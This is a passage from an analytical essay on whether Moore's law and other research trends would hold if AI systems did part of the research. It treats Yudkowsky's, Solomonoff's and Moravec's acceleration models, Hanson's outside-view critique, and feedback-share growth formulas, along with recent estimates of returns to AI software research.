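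The failures weaken the proposed remedy, but they do not refute Lucas's argument about what happens when behaviour depends on the policy rule. A parameter called deep can still drift if the model leaves out something important, such as habits or how people actually form expectations. Lucas and Thomas Sargent accepted in 1981 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question. Whether λ and β in the idea production function are structural is also an empirical question.

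### When the critique matters

How far a fitted parameter moves depends on how much the input process changes and how sensitive the parameter is to it. In Rudebusch's simulations, roughly doubling the Fed's response to inflation usually caused no detectable shift in the fitted parameters. With the same change in policy, making output more sensitive to interest rates raised the detection rate in one case from 16% to 45%.

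The policy change must also last for forecast errors to accumulate. A temporary tax credit can make a forecast wrong at once, but most of the error ends when the credit does. Christopher Sims made the related objection in 1982 that people may never have regarded the old rule as permanent. If they already expected policy to alternate between two rules, a switch may change their behaviour little.

The critique matters most when the input changes in a way it has not changed before. If similar changes have already occurred, the old data contain some evidence of the response, and a parameter that remained stable through those changes has passed a relevant test. Otherwise, even a long record of stability covers only the conditions that occurred. Rudebusch accepts that this limit applies to his own results, since a model that remained stable through the Fed's past policy changes may still be unsuitable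 for judging a rule unlike any the Fed has followed.

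## The argument that faster researchers would break Moore's law

If AI systems took over chip research, the input behind Moore's law would change in a way it never has before. Yudkowsky (2013) applied the Lucas critique to this case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on how quickly AI systems would improve if they could use their abilities to improve themselves. He introduced the problem by recounting a conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

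### The exchange with Kurzweil

Kurzweil had drawn a graph in which the computing power that $1,000 would buy followed a single Moore's law trend past the power of one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked him whether it made sense to extend a trend that humans had produced into a period when minds with a billion times as much computing power could do the research. Kurzweil answered that these minds were what would keep the trend going.

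On this view, Moore's law comes first and machine intelligence supplies whatever is needed to sustain it. Yudkowsky reverses the order, arguing that chips improve because people work on them, using the knowledge and tools that earlier work produced. The doubling time should therefore be "a function of the engineers" rather than of calendar time, and faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He adds that Kurzweil was replying on the spot and seems to have changed his position since.

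Yudkowsky (2008), in the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares the hypothesis that computing power grows exponentially with calendar time to the hypothesis that it grows exponentially with the time researchers experience while working. Past data fit both equally well, because human brains have always run at the same speed and the two kinds of time have therefore passed together. The only reason to prefer the second hypothesis comes from knowledge of how people make chips.

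### Eighteen months, then nine

To show how much depends on this choice, Yudkowsky supposed that the researchers run on the computers they design. The 2008 version used uploads, which are software copies of human brains. The first doubling of computer speed takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes nine months of calendar time, and the one after that takes four and a half:

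18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

After 36 months, computers would be infinitely fast. The same reasoning works without separate steps. Let y be the time the researchers have experienced and t calendar time, in units that make the constants equal to 1. Computer speed is e^y, and it also determines how fast y passes, so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. For a doubling time of 18 months, that happens after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The date is earlier because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

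Yudkowsky presented this as an extrapolation just as naive as Kurzweil's, in the opposite direction, rather than as a forecast. He wrote that we might not believe even the rough shape of the curve. In 2008 he had called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires robots and sensors to speed up along with thought, and it ignores physical limits. He did want to keep the qualitative prediction that research should go substantially faster if researchers can turn their results into faster thinking.

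Obstacles would not necessarily make that prediction wrong. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined that chips made by ordinary humans would stagnate from 2020 to 2030. Uploads would need the same ten years of experienced time to get past the obstacle. But if they had started at human speed in 2008 and doubled their speed every 18 months of experienced time, they would be thinking 256 times as fast when they reached it, and those ten years would take about two weeks of calendar time.

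### Earlier versions

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, had published a similar calculation decades before in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the computer science community. The cost of computing halved every four years with humans alone, and would halve every two years if AI systems doubled the effective size of the community.

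He then assumed that people spend a fixed sum each year on more AI researchers, who become cheaper as computing does. If the sum would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity each year at starting prices, the community's capacity becomes infinite in his equations after about 11 years. With a tenth of that money, this takes about 21.5 years. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still considered it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

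The roboticist Hans Moravec let computers take over more gradually. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed V. Humans add knowledge at a steady pace, and computers add it in proportion to their speed, so that

growth rate of V = 1 + V.

The 1 is the human contribution. While V is small, computers follow an ordinary Moore's law. Later the growth rate rises, and V again becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec called his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened it, the infinity was hard to remove, but it disappeared if computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, which made progress exponential.

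Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to one equation in which the speed of improvement is a power of the technology's current level. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power makes the level infinite in a finite time. This takes 10 units of time with a power of 1.1 and 100 units with a power of 1.01, where one unit is the time the technology would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its initial growth rate. An infinity 100 units away has little practical meaning, since other limits would almost certainly matter first.

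Other writers used Moore's law to predict when human-level AI would arrive and expected faster progress afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his date largely on the steady progress of hardware, and expected much faster progress once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) predicted a feedback loop in which AIs help build better AIs, but he doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also noted that the chip industry's research spending, then $20 to $30 billion a year, had been growing, and that progress could slow when funding levelled off.

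### The same omission in the counterargument

Like the trends they criticise, these calculations leave out growth in the number of researchers. Moravec wrote that in the old days "an essentially constant number of humans" had produced Moore's law. Solomonoff's equations also give steady exponential progress for a community of constant size, and the 36-month sum counts only the speed of researchers. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, so part of the progress that the calculations attribute to a fixed group of people came from adding more researchers.

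Leaving out this growth amounts to setting β to zero in the idea production function, which means that further percentage gains never become harder. Including rising difficulty also makes it possible to assess Kurzweil's other suggestion, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machine intelligence became better at improving them, which would keep the doubling time constant.

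Some evidence supports him. Chips did not double any faster even though research effort grew and researchers had far better computers. Growing ability and growing difficulty have roughly cancelled out for four decades.

Suppose a fixed number of uploads do all the research, λ is 1, and the first doubling takes 18 months. Each doubling of performance multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^β but also lets the uploads work twice as fast, so each doubling takes (2^β)/2 times as long as the one before.

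| β | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the naive sum | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite after 36 months |
| 0.2, estimate for chips | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 | Infinite after 42 months |
| 1 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Moore's law continues |
| 3.4, estimate for the US economy | 18, 95, 501, 2,646 | Progress nearly stops |

Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to a β of 1. If β had been 1 in the past, research effort would have had to grow as fast as transistor counts to maintain the trend, rising more than a millionfold by 2014 instead of the actual 18-fold. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with a similar observation, that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

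Yudkowsky replied that if difficulty rose along a regular curve steep enough to prevent acceleration, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential progress they did. As he stated it, this reply leaves out the growth in the number of engineers. With a β of 0.2, a constant number of humans would have fallen behind the exponential, but progress by uploads would still accelerate. Once the growth in effort is included, the reply works for chips, and Kurzweil would have to claim that difficulty will start rising much faster just as AI takes over the research. The reply fails for a field where progress becomes harder as quickly as it has in the US economy, because the past record is consistent with a β well above 1.

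Hal Finney made a related objection to Moravec, quoted in the email *Re: Hans Moravec*. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The email argues that a more serious problem is that exercises like Moravec's try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

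### Hanson's case for measured curves

An obvious complaint about this argument is that nobody can observe "difficulty" the way they can count transistors. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, made a more general version of this complaint, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. Hanson wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things". New mechanisms and abstractions are very easy to invent, he argued, so people should test them on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to a distant future.

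Hanson also drew on psychological research about the *outside view*, predicting a case from the record of similar ones instead of from its details. People who picture how they will do their Christmas shopping predict that they will finish earlier than they do, and would do better to ask when they finished last year. Hanson expected believers in a coming AI transition to explain why their case was an exception, as investors had done for internet companies.

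This criticism applies to the table above, because nobody has tested the equation behind it on a period when chip research accelerated sharply. Fitted slopes, by contrast, have passed thousands of hindcasts.

Hanson, however, used his method to forecast a jump in economic growth, not to defend Moore's law. He found that the world economy and its precursors had grown steadily for long periods, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump might be due within a century or so, after which the economy would double every week to month instead of roughly every fifteen years. He too thought a change in the source of skilled labour would end the old growth rate. In his scenario, firms can add workers almost immediately by running more emulations of human brains on computers.

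The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how to predict the new rate. Yudkowsky argued that making minds faster, larger or better designed would matter more than adding more of them, and that Hanson's estimates were too low because his model left out these improvements. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he thought it was negligible.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the outside view is that people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil compared the arrival of machine intelligence with the history of Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with the start of farming and industry. An online commenter compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. These comparisons all use real events but lead to completely different predictions. Yudkowsky grants that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He claims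 only that picking a reference class doesn't solve this problem when the new case differs more from the old cases than the old cases differ from each other.

He also gives the extreme example of minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would experience a year every 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 calendar months to produce their next generation of computers. The example is persuasive against a law that depends on calendar time alone, but it doesn't help with the practical question of how much AI systems would speed up research if they did a tenth or half of it. Hanson's demand for tested relationships is hardest to dismiss on that question, because the answer depends on particular numbers.

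### A record of many kinds of hardware

According to Bostrom, Moore's law in its broad sense has continued through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very large numbers of components. Because the trend held through so many changes, it seems to depend little on the details of the technology. Yudkowsky noted that a defender could therefore argue, though Kurzweil had not, that Moore's law should carry more weight than speculation about superintelligent machines, because we have long experience of the law and none of such machines.

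The record is good evidence that the trend can outlast a particular kind of device. But humans designed all those devices, and Yudkowsky points out that human brains of essentially constant design have produced all known technological progress. To use Haavelmo's term, the trend has shown some autonomy from the hardware, but nobody has been able to observe whether it would also hold if the researchers changed.

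People have also had some freedom to choose which measure counts as Moore's law. Single-processor speed fell off its trend in 2004, while transistor density stayed on trend. Bostrom proposed restating the law as a trend in computing power per dollar, since computers could still improve after transistors stopped shrinking. That is sensible for forecasting AI, but if people switch to whichever measure is still on trend, the law will look more durable than any single measure has been.

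### How far the comparison with Lucas holds

Lucas's explanation relied on expectations. The chip example is closer to Haavelmo's example of the car, because the change is in who does the work and does not depend on what anyone expects.

Yudkowsky gives an even clearer example of a pattern that failed without any change in expectations, although he uses it for another purpose. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value. Before the final pull, Fermi announced that this time it would not level off. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. An observer extrapolating from the earlier steps would have expected it to settle again, but Fermi predicted correctly because he understood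 how neutrons multiply in uranium. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody understands the improvement of AI systems nearly as well.

A second difference is that Lucas criticised economists who changed the inputs but kept the old parameters, whereas a Moore's law forecaster has no research input to change, so the forecast goes wrong at an earlier stage. Lucas's objection applies more directly to the 36-month calculation, which is meant to correct Moore's law, than to Moore's law itself. The calculation changes the input by replacing humans with much faster researchers, but it keeps the old parameter by assuming that each month they experience will yield as much progress as a month of human work did.

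Expectations have some influence on chip development. According to Bostrom, manufacturers rely on Moore's law when they decide what they must develop to remain competitive. If they came to expect AI to speed up their rivals, they might increase their research budgets before AI had done much of the research.

AI's share of research can also grow gradually, whereas a tax credit starts on a particular date. In Moravec's equation, with an initial doubling time of 18 months, the computers' contribution takes 4.8 years to rise from 1% to 10% of the human one. Over those years the doubling time falls only to about 16 months, a change that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After another 3.7 years the two contributions are equal and growth is twice as fast as it was with humans alone. The equation reaches infinity 18 months later. Someone who refitted the trend every year would therefore make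 small forecasting errors for a long time and then very large ones.

### Three separate conclusions

The argument supports only the claim that the slope may change. People often conflate this with the claims that the slope will rise and that the old data are useless. If AI supplies a large share of the research, the growth of research effort and the returns to it could both change, and the fitted trend doesn't show by how much or in which direction.

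Concluding that the slope will rise requires additional evidence on several points, including that total research effort will grow faster than before. AI could be useful without causing this, for instance if firms used it to do the same research more cheaply. If the number of human researchers stopped growing and AI raised total effort by only 3.5% a year, half the old rate, the long-run slope for chips would fall from 35% to 17.5%, assuming returns of 5.

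Arguments for rapid progress therefore need an estimate of the size of AI's contribution, but they do not always include one. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book on the subject, one participant noted that Bostrom's case depended on a huge increase in the effort going into AI. The participant found the arguments too qualitative to show that anything unusual would happen, because effort on all kinds of projects increases all the time.

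The argument also requires that returns to research not fall too far. AI researchers who all pursued the same ideas would add less than their number suggests, which would lower λ. The work that computers cannot speed up must also not limit overall progress too much. Suppose that half of each 18-month doubling initially consists of experiments and factory construction, and that only the thinking speeds up, taking half as long with each doubling. Successive doublings would then take 18, 13.5, 11.3 and 10.1 months, but never less than nine, so the slope would at most double. If the physical work also took 10% longer with each doubling, the doubling time would fall to about 13 months and then increase again. By the ninth doubling it would be over 19 months, longer than before AI.

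Yudkowsky predicted a rising slope, but his scenario assumes most of the conditions that a rising slope requires. The researchers speed up in proportion to the chips they design, and in the 2008 version their robots, sensors and customers speed up too. The further AI systems are from meeting these conditions, the less his scenario supports the prediction. Whether a rise would continue or level off depends on both the feedback share and the returns to research.

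The old data can still be useful, and Yudkowsky himself wanted to use them to test causal models. In chess, for example, a curve of playing strength over time combines the effects of faster computers and better programs. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. This comparison shows that better programs contributed a great deal on their own, which the curve alone could not show.

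The record of Moore's law is useful in the same way. Any proposed values of λ and β have to fit the past growth of transistor counts and research effort, which is enough to make Kurzweil's β of 1 implausible for chips. But forecasters cannot use the record to compare the value of a month of an AI system's research with a month of an engineer's, because no such system took part in the research it covers.

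## Which parameters survive when AI does part of the research

Nobody has yet measured how much an AI system contributes to research compared with an engineer, but one can assume a value and calculate the effect on the trend. In the simplest model, AI can change the slope of Moore's law a great deal even if λ, the effect of extra research effort, and β, the rising difficulty of further gains, keep their old values. There is little evidence on whether they would.

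### The slope when AI takes over part of the work

Let L be human research effort and A the technology's performance. Suppose that they combine into total research effort as

R = L^(1−s) · A^s.

As before, s is the feedback share, and human effort has the remaining weight, 1 − s. When s is 0.10, AI does roughly a tenth of the research, and 1% more human effort raises total research effort by only 0.9%.

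1. The growth rate of total effort is a weighted average: g_R = (1−s)·g_L + s·g_A.
2. On balanced growth, the idea production function requires λ·g_R = β·g_A.
3. Inserting the first equation into the second and solving for g_A gives

g_A = λ(1−s)·g_L/(β − λs).

The table uses the chip estimates, with λ = 1, β = 0.2 and human effort growing by 6.8% a year. It assumes AI takes over its share all at once, without changing the total amount of research at that moment.

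| Feedback share s | Slope after 10 years | Slope after 20 years | Long-run slope | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% | 34% | 2.0 years |
| 0.05 | 38% | 40% | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 0.10 | 43% | 50% | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 0.15 | 49% | 66% | 116% | 0.6 years |
| 0.20 | 59% | 101% | No balanced growth | – |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast for chips. The feedback shares are invented, and physical limits could stop progress long before it reached 116% a year.

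β and λ are the same in every row. Someone who knew them, along with the growth of human effort and the feedback share, could have calculated each slope in advance. Extrapolating the old slope of 34% would give the right answer only in the first row. Extrapolating from Wright's law would have the same problem. If cumulative production kept growing at its old rate, the fitted exponent would rise in proportion to the slope, by 27% in the long run with s at 0.05.

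At a feedback share of 0.20, the formula's denominator is zero and the growth rate keeps rising, by about 5% of its own value every year. At 0.25 it rises faster, and performance becomes infinite in the equations after about 27 years. The threshold is β/λ, or 1/r, so it depends on how one measures past research. The industry-wide measures of chip research give values of r between 4.6 and 7.3, and so thresholds between 0.14 and 0.22. A feedback share of 0.15 would produce steady growth under some of these measures and runaway growth under others.

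The table's results also depend on firms expanding their human research effort as before, instead of using AI to save on engineers. With s at 0.10, the long-run slope falls below the original 34% if human effort grows by less than 3.8% a year. If human effort stops growing, the slope declines towards zero for any feedback share below the threshold.

The unknown value of AI research has little effect on the long-run slope. If each month of AI work contributes only a tenth as much as the model assumes, and s is 0.10, total effort is about 21% lower, because 0.1^0.10 is 0.79. Progress is 21% slower at first but approaches the same 61% a year. The long-run slope changes only if s or the relative value of AI and human work changes over time.

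### When feedback lowers the slope

Raising the feedback share s speeds up progress only if the technology was already improving faster than human effort was growing. This is because a higher s shifts weight in total effort from human effort, which grows at g_L, to the technology, which grows at g_A. Chips met this condition, improving by about 34% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%. In general, the condition requires returns to research above 1, which is the same as β below λ.

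The condition fails for the US economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a β of 3.1 from the journal version of the study by Bloom and colleagues, slightly below the working paper's 3.4. With λ at 1, productivity grows about a third as fast as research effort. If a fifth of research in such an economy came to depend on the general level of technology (s = 0.2), long-run productivity growth would fall by about 14%.

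Total research would probably jump before this fall, because firms would hand work to machines only if the machines did it better or more cheaply. It would then grow more slowly, because a fifth of it would depend on an input that improves more slowly than the human workforce expands. Firms could avoid much of the decline by giving the work back to people, if enough people still knew how to do it.

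If r is exactly 1, human effort and the technology grow at the same rate, and shifting weight between them does not change the long-run slope. Much of the disagreement about AI software is over whether r is above or below 1.

### Replacing researchers or adding to them

The first equation gives human effort less weight as AI gains more. A different assumption is that AI adds to what people do without reducing the weight of their work:

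R = L · A^s.

Doubling the number of researchers now doubles total effort whatever the value of s. This would suit a tool that makes every researcher more productive at every task. The long-run slope is then

g_A = r·g_L/(1 − r·s),

the formula that also describes feedback through research budgets. AI multiplies the old slope by 1/(1 − r·s), which is above 1 for any positive s below the threshold. The slope can therefore rise even where r is below 1.

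The next table compares the two assumptions for a feedback share of 0.10, with λ = 1 and the same growth in human effort throughout.

| β | Change in slope if AI replaces human weight | Change in slope if AI adds to human effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | +80% | +100% |
| 1 | None | +11% |
| 3.1 (US economy) | −7% | +3% |

Whether AI replaces human weight or adds to human effort makes little difference for chips, because the technology improves so fast that its own growth dominates. For a slowly improving technology, it determines whether AI raises or lowers the slope. Past data are unlikely to show which is right, because the test is how much an extra researcher contributes once AI does part of the work, and the two cases differ little at a feedback share of 0.10. At that share, doubling the human researchers multiplies total effort by 1.87 if AI replaces human weight and by 2 if it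 adds to human effort.

Real laboratories probably have both kinds of AI. A program that checks everybody's code supplements human effort, while one that takes over a class of experiments reduces the share of the work that depends on people.

### What past feedback does to the estimate of β

These calculations set β to 0.2 and assume no feedback in the past. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips already power better chip-design tools, a contribution that research spending figures mostly omit.

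Let s0 be the feedback share during the fitting period, and suppose that an economist counts only the human part of research. With λ at 1, the economist estimates β as g_L/g_A. By the formula for the slope, this ratio equals

estimated β = (β − s0)/(1 − s0).

The estimate is too low when the true β is below 1, as it seems to be for chips. The technology looks easier to improve than it is, because the economist credits human researchers with progress that their computers helped make. If the estimate is 0.2 and s0 was 0.05, the true β is 0.24. If the true β is above 1, the estimate is too high.

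The forecast error depends on whether the forecaster knows the total feedback share or only how much AI has raised it. Suppose AI brings the total share to 0.10. A forecaster who assumes it started at zero, with β at 0.2, predicts a long-run slope of 61%. If the share was already 0.05, the true β of 0.24 gives a slope of only 44%, and if it was already 0.10, the slope stays at 34%. A forecaster who knows only that AI has raised the share by 0.05 does much better. Assuming a starting share of zero then gives a predicted slope of 43%, within a percentage point of the true 44%. Errors in β and the initial share s0 largely cancel out for a small increase, so measuring the change in feedback is more useful than guessing its total.

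The same bias would mislead an economist who refitted the equation after AI arrived but still counted only human researchers. With a true β of 0.2 and a new feedback share of 0.05, the estimate would fall to about 0.16. Ideas would seem to have become easier to find because more of the research was going uncounted.

### Whether λ and β would stay the same

Dividing the top and bottom of the slope formula by β gives

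g_A = r(1−s)·g_L/(1 − r·s).

Only the ratio r matters, so not knowing λ and β separately is harmless unless AI changes one of them.

λ is probably the more vulnerable of the two parameters, because AI researchers may duplicate each other's work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, since each result determines the next question. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cites limits of this kind as an objection to the usual way of predicting rapid progress, which is to extrapolate from past growth rates. If λ fell from 1 to 0.75 while β stayed at 0.2, a feedback share of 0.10 would produce a long-run slope of 37% instead of 61%, eliminating nearly all the gain from AI.

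AI and human effort may also not be interchangeable at any fixed rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. In the feedback-share model, more efficient AI resembles a larger workforce and raises A, while more capable AI takes over new tasks and raises s. A forecaster who holds s constant therefore assumes that capability does not change.

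An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that s can also fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors achieved a 1% speedup for roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. An obvious explanation is that they picked the easy improvements and could not find the hard ones. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models might do better. But if the pattern is general, returns on the first thousand dollars of AI research are a poor predictor of returns on the next million.

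The evidence that λ and β describe a stable causal relationship was modest even before AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reexamined data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 yearly observations contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Their best estimate of r was 0.25, near the published figure of 0.32, but they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. They conclude that belief in the effect must rest on other evidence or arguments. Few people think productivity would have grown as it did without research, but that belief does not determine the value of λ.

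A rising β within each product is also compatible with a different theory of growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes one in which entrepreneurs replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that still has room for improvement. Each product then gets harder to improve even if progress as a whole does not get harder. On that theory, a β fitted to chips or corn describes how improving that product gets harder over time, and would be a poor basis for predicting what AI researchers could do if they were free to start new kinds of product.

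The usual estimate of r, the growth rate of the technology divided by that of research effort, is also correct only on balanced growth, so it becomes unreliable when AI speeds up research, which is also when r becomes important. Suppose that AI doubled the growth of chip research from 6.8% to 13.6% a year. Performance would still improve by about 34% a year at first, so the ratio would drop from 5 to 2.5, although the true returns had not changed. The ratio would recover over a decade or more as performance growth caught up.

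### Returns to research on software

For AI systems, the most relevant r is that of software research, which covers training methods, model designs and other improvements that do not need better chips. If AI could do all of this research, s would be 1. Progress with fixed hardware would then accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1.

Small differences around that value have large effects. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 1, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. With an r of 1.26, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take less than three years. With an r of 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer, and ten doublings take more than ten years.

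Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. They found 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. In the other fields they had little data and could give only wide ranges.

| Field | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical formulas) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 0.25–3.10 |

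Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. In the other three fields, the data cannot tell accelerating progress from slowing progress.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compare estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every four months. The first figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settle on a doubling of software efficiency every six months. They think this probably outpaced the growth of research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, which would make r greater than 1. They also think developers could plausibly work around two possible obstacles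 to acceleration, limited computing power for experiments and the length of training runs.

Their conclusion depends heavily on what counts as research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples each year. If the number of researchers doubles each year, r is 2, but if effort triples, r is only 1.3. AI companies have increased both their staff and the computing power they use for experiments, and Erdil and colleagues warn that leaving out the computing power would credit its contribution to people. The conclusion also depends on the choice of fields. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms in general in which almost half of the classes showed essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades. Returns fitted to AI's recent past might not apply to whatever replaces its current methods.

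### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, tried to determine whether the feedback in AI research is already strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*. They define this as AI progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

They combine human researchers, computing power for experiments and AI researchers into one measure of effort. Acceleration then requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

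- the returns to research, r;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks;
- the number of points that AI gains for each proportional improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning a reduction in the computing power needed to train a model of given ability.

The second number multiplied by the third is the feedback share s, so their condition is r·s > 1.

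Assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The third number comes from the relationship between training compute and the index, which gives about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement. Acceleration therefore requires research effort to rise by about 1/6.5, or 15%, per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise the company's research productivity by about 15% for progress to accelerate.

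Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual rise is 9% per point. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from around the start of this period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also point out that research uses inputs other than labour, so total output rises by less than staff productivity.

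The 9% corresponds to a feedback share of about 0.56. With r at 1, that share would leave long-run growth unchanged if AI replaced human weight, but would more than double it if AI added to human effort. AI feedback can therefore greatly alter a trend even when AI research is well below the threshold.

The threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the full process of building a model. A tenfold gain would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But a gain that fast does not fit well with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement, algorithms alone would add 15 points a year, almost as much as Claude gained from all sources in well over a year.

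Another method suggests that the 9% is too high. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the rise in research effort per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a factor for the value of better AI relative to more copies of it. Estimates published in 2023, which may be out of date, put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching 9% would require AI systems to account for roughly 30 to 60% of research spending, and reaching 15% would require at least half. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share but assume that it is still low.

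The averaging over 16 points matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to have a larger effect as AI becomes more useful for research. If the first eight points raised research effort by only 20% in total, the last eight would have to raise it by about 15% per point to produce the fourfold gain, which is right at the threshold. So if the survey is accurate, feedback may already have reached the threshold even though the average is 9%.

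The assumption that research effort triples each year may also be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept their figure, partly because nobody knows how large that share is and partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. They do not expect the ratio of growth rates to remain a valid measure of r if feedback pushes AI off its steady path.

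Their appendix gives an example of a parameter that could change with its regime, much as Lucas described. Algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is a fixed property of the technology, better algorithms would stop helping once computing power stopped growing. But companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have reason to look for algorithms that do more with small runs. The past bias towards large runs would then be a poor guide, because growth in computing power partly caused it.

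Feedback can also be strong for one kind of ability and weak for others. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress may accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a known algorithm faster. That alone could speed up the research that improves those abilities, while broader abilities and their effect on the economy stayed close to the old trend.

### Several technologies at once

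A forecaster can estimate a technology's own feedback share correctly and still miss feedback that runs through another technology. Suppose chip research has an r of 5 and gets no feedback from chips themselves. If AI software improves threefold each year and every 1% of that progress raises effective chip research by 0.01%, effective chip research grows 1.1 percentage points a year faster, which in the long run adds 5.5 points to the slope of Moore's law.

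The effect is larger if the influence is mutual. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI software eventually leads to another 0.5% through AI's own contribution to software research, and that chips have an equally strong loop. An outside improvement of 1% in either then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. If each 1% improvement in either technology also improves the other by 0.3%, an outside improvement of 1% in both grows to 5% in each. If the cross-effect is 0.5%, the sum has no limit, although each loop alone would give only 2%.

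*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this model to any number of sectors and includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

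This result is compatible with the finding that feedback is still below the threshold, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of today's partial automation. The two studies share an author, Basil Halperin. The simulation's most useful point is that even a small amount of automation in the other sectors can matter, because it connects fast-improving software to technologies whose returns to research may be higher.

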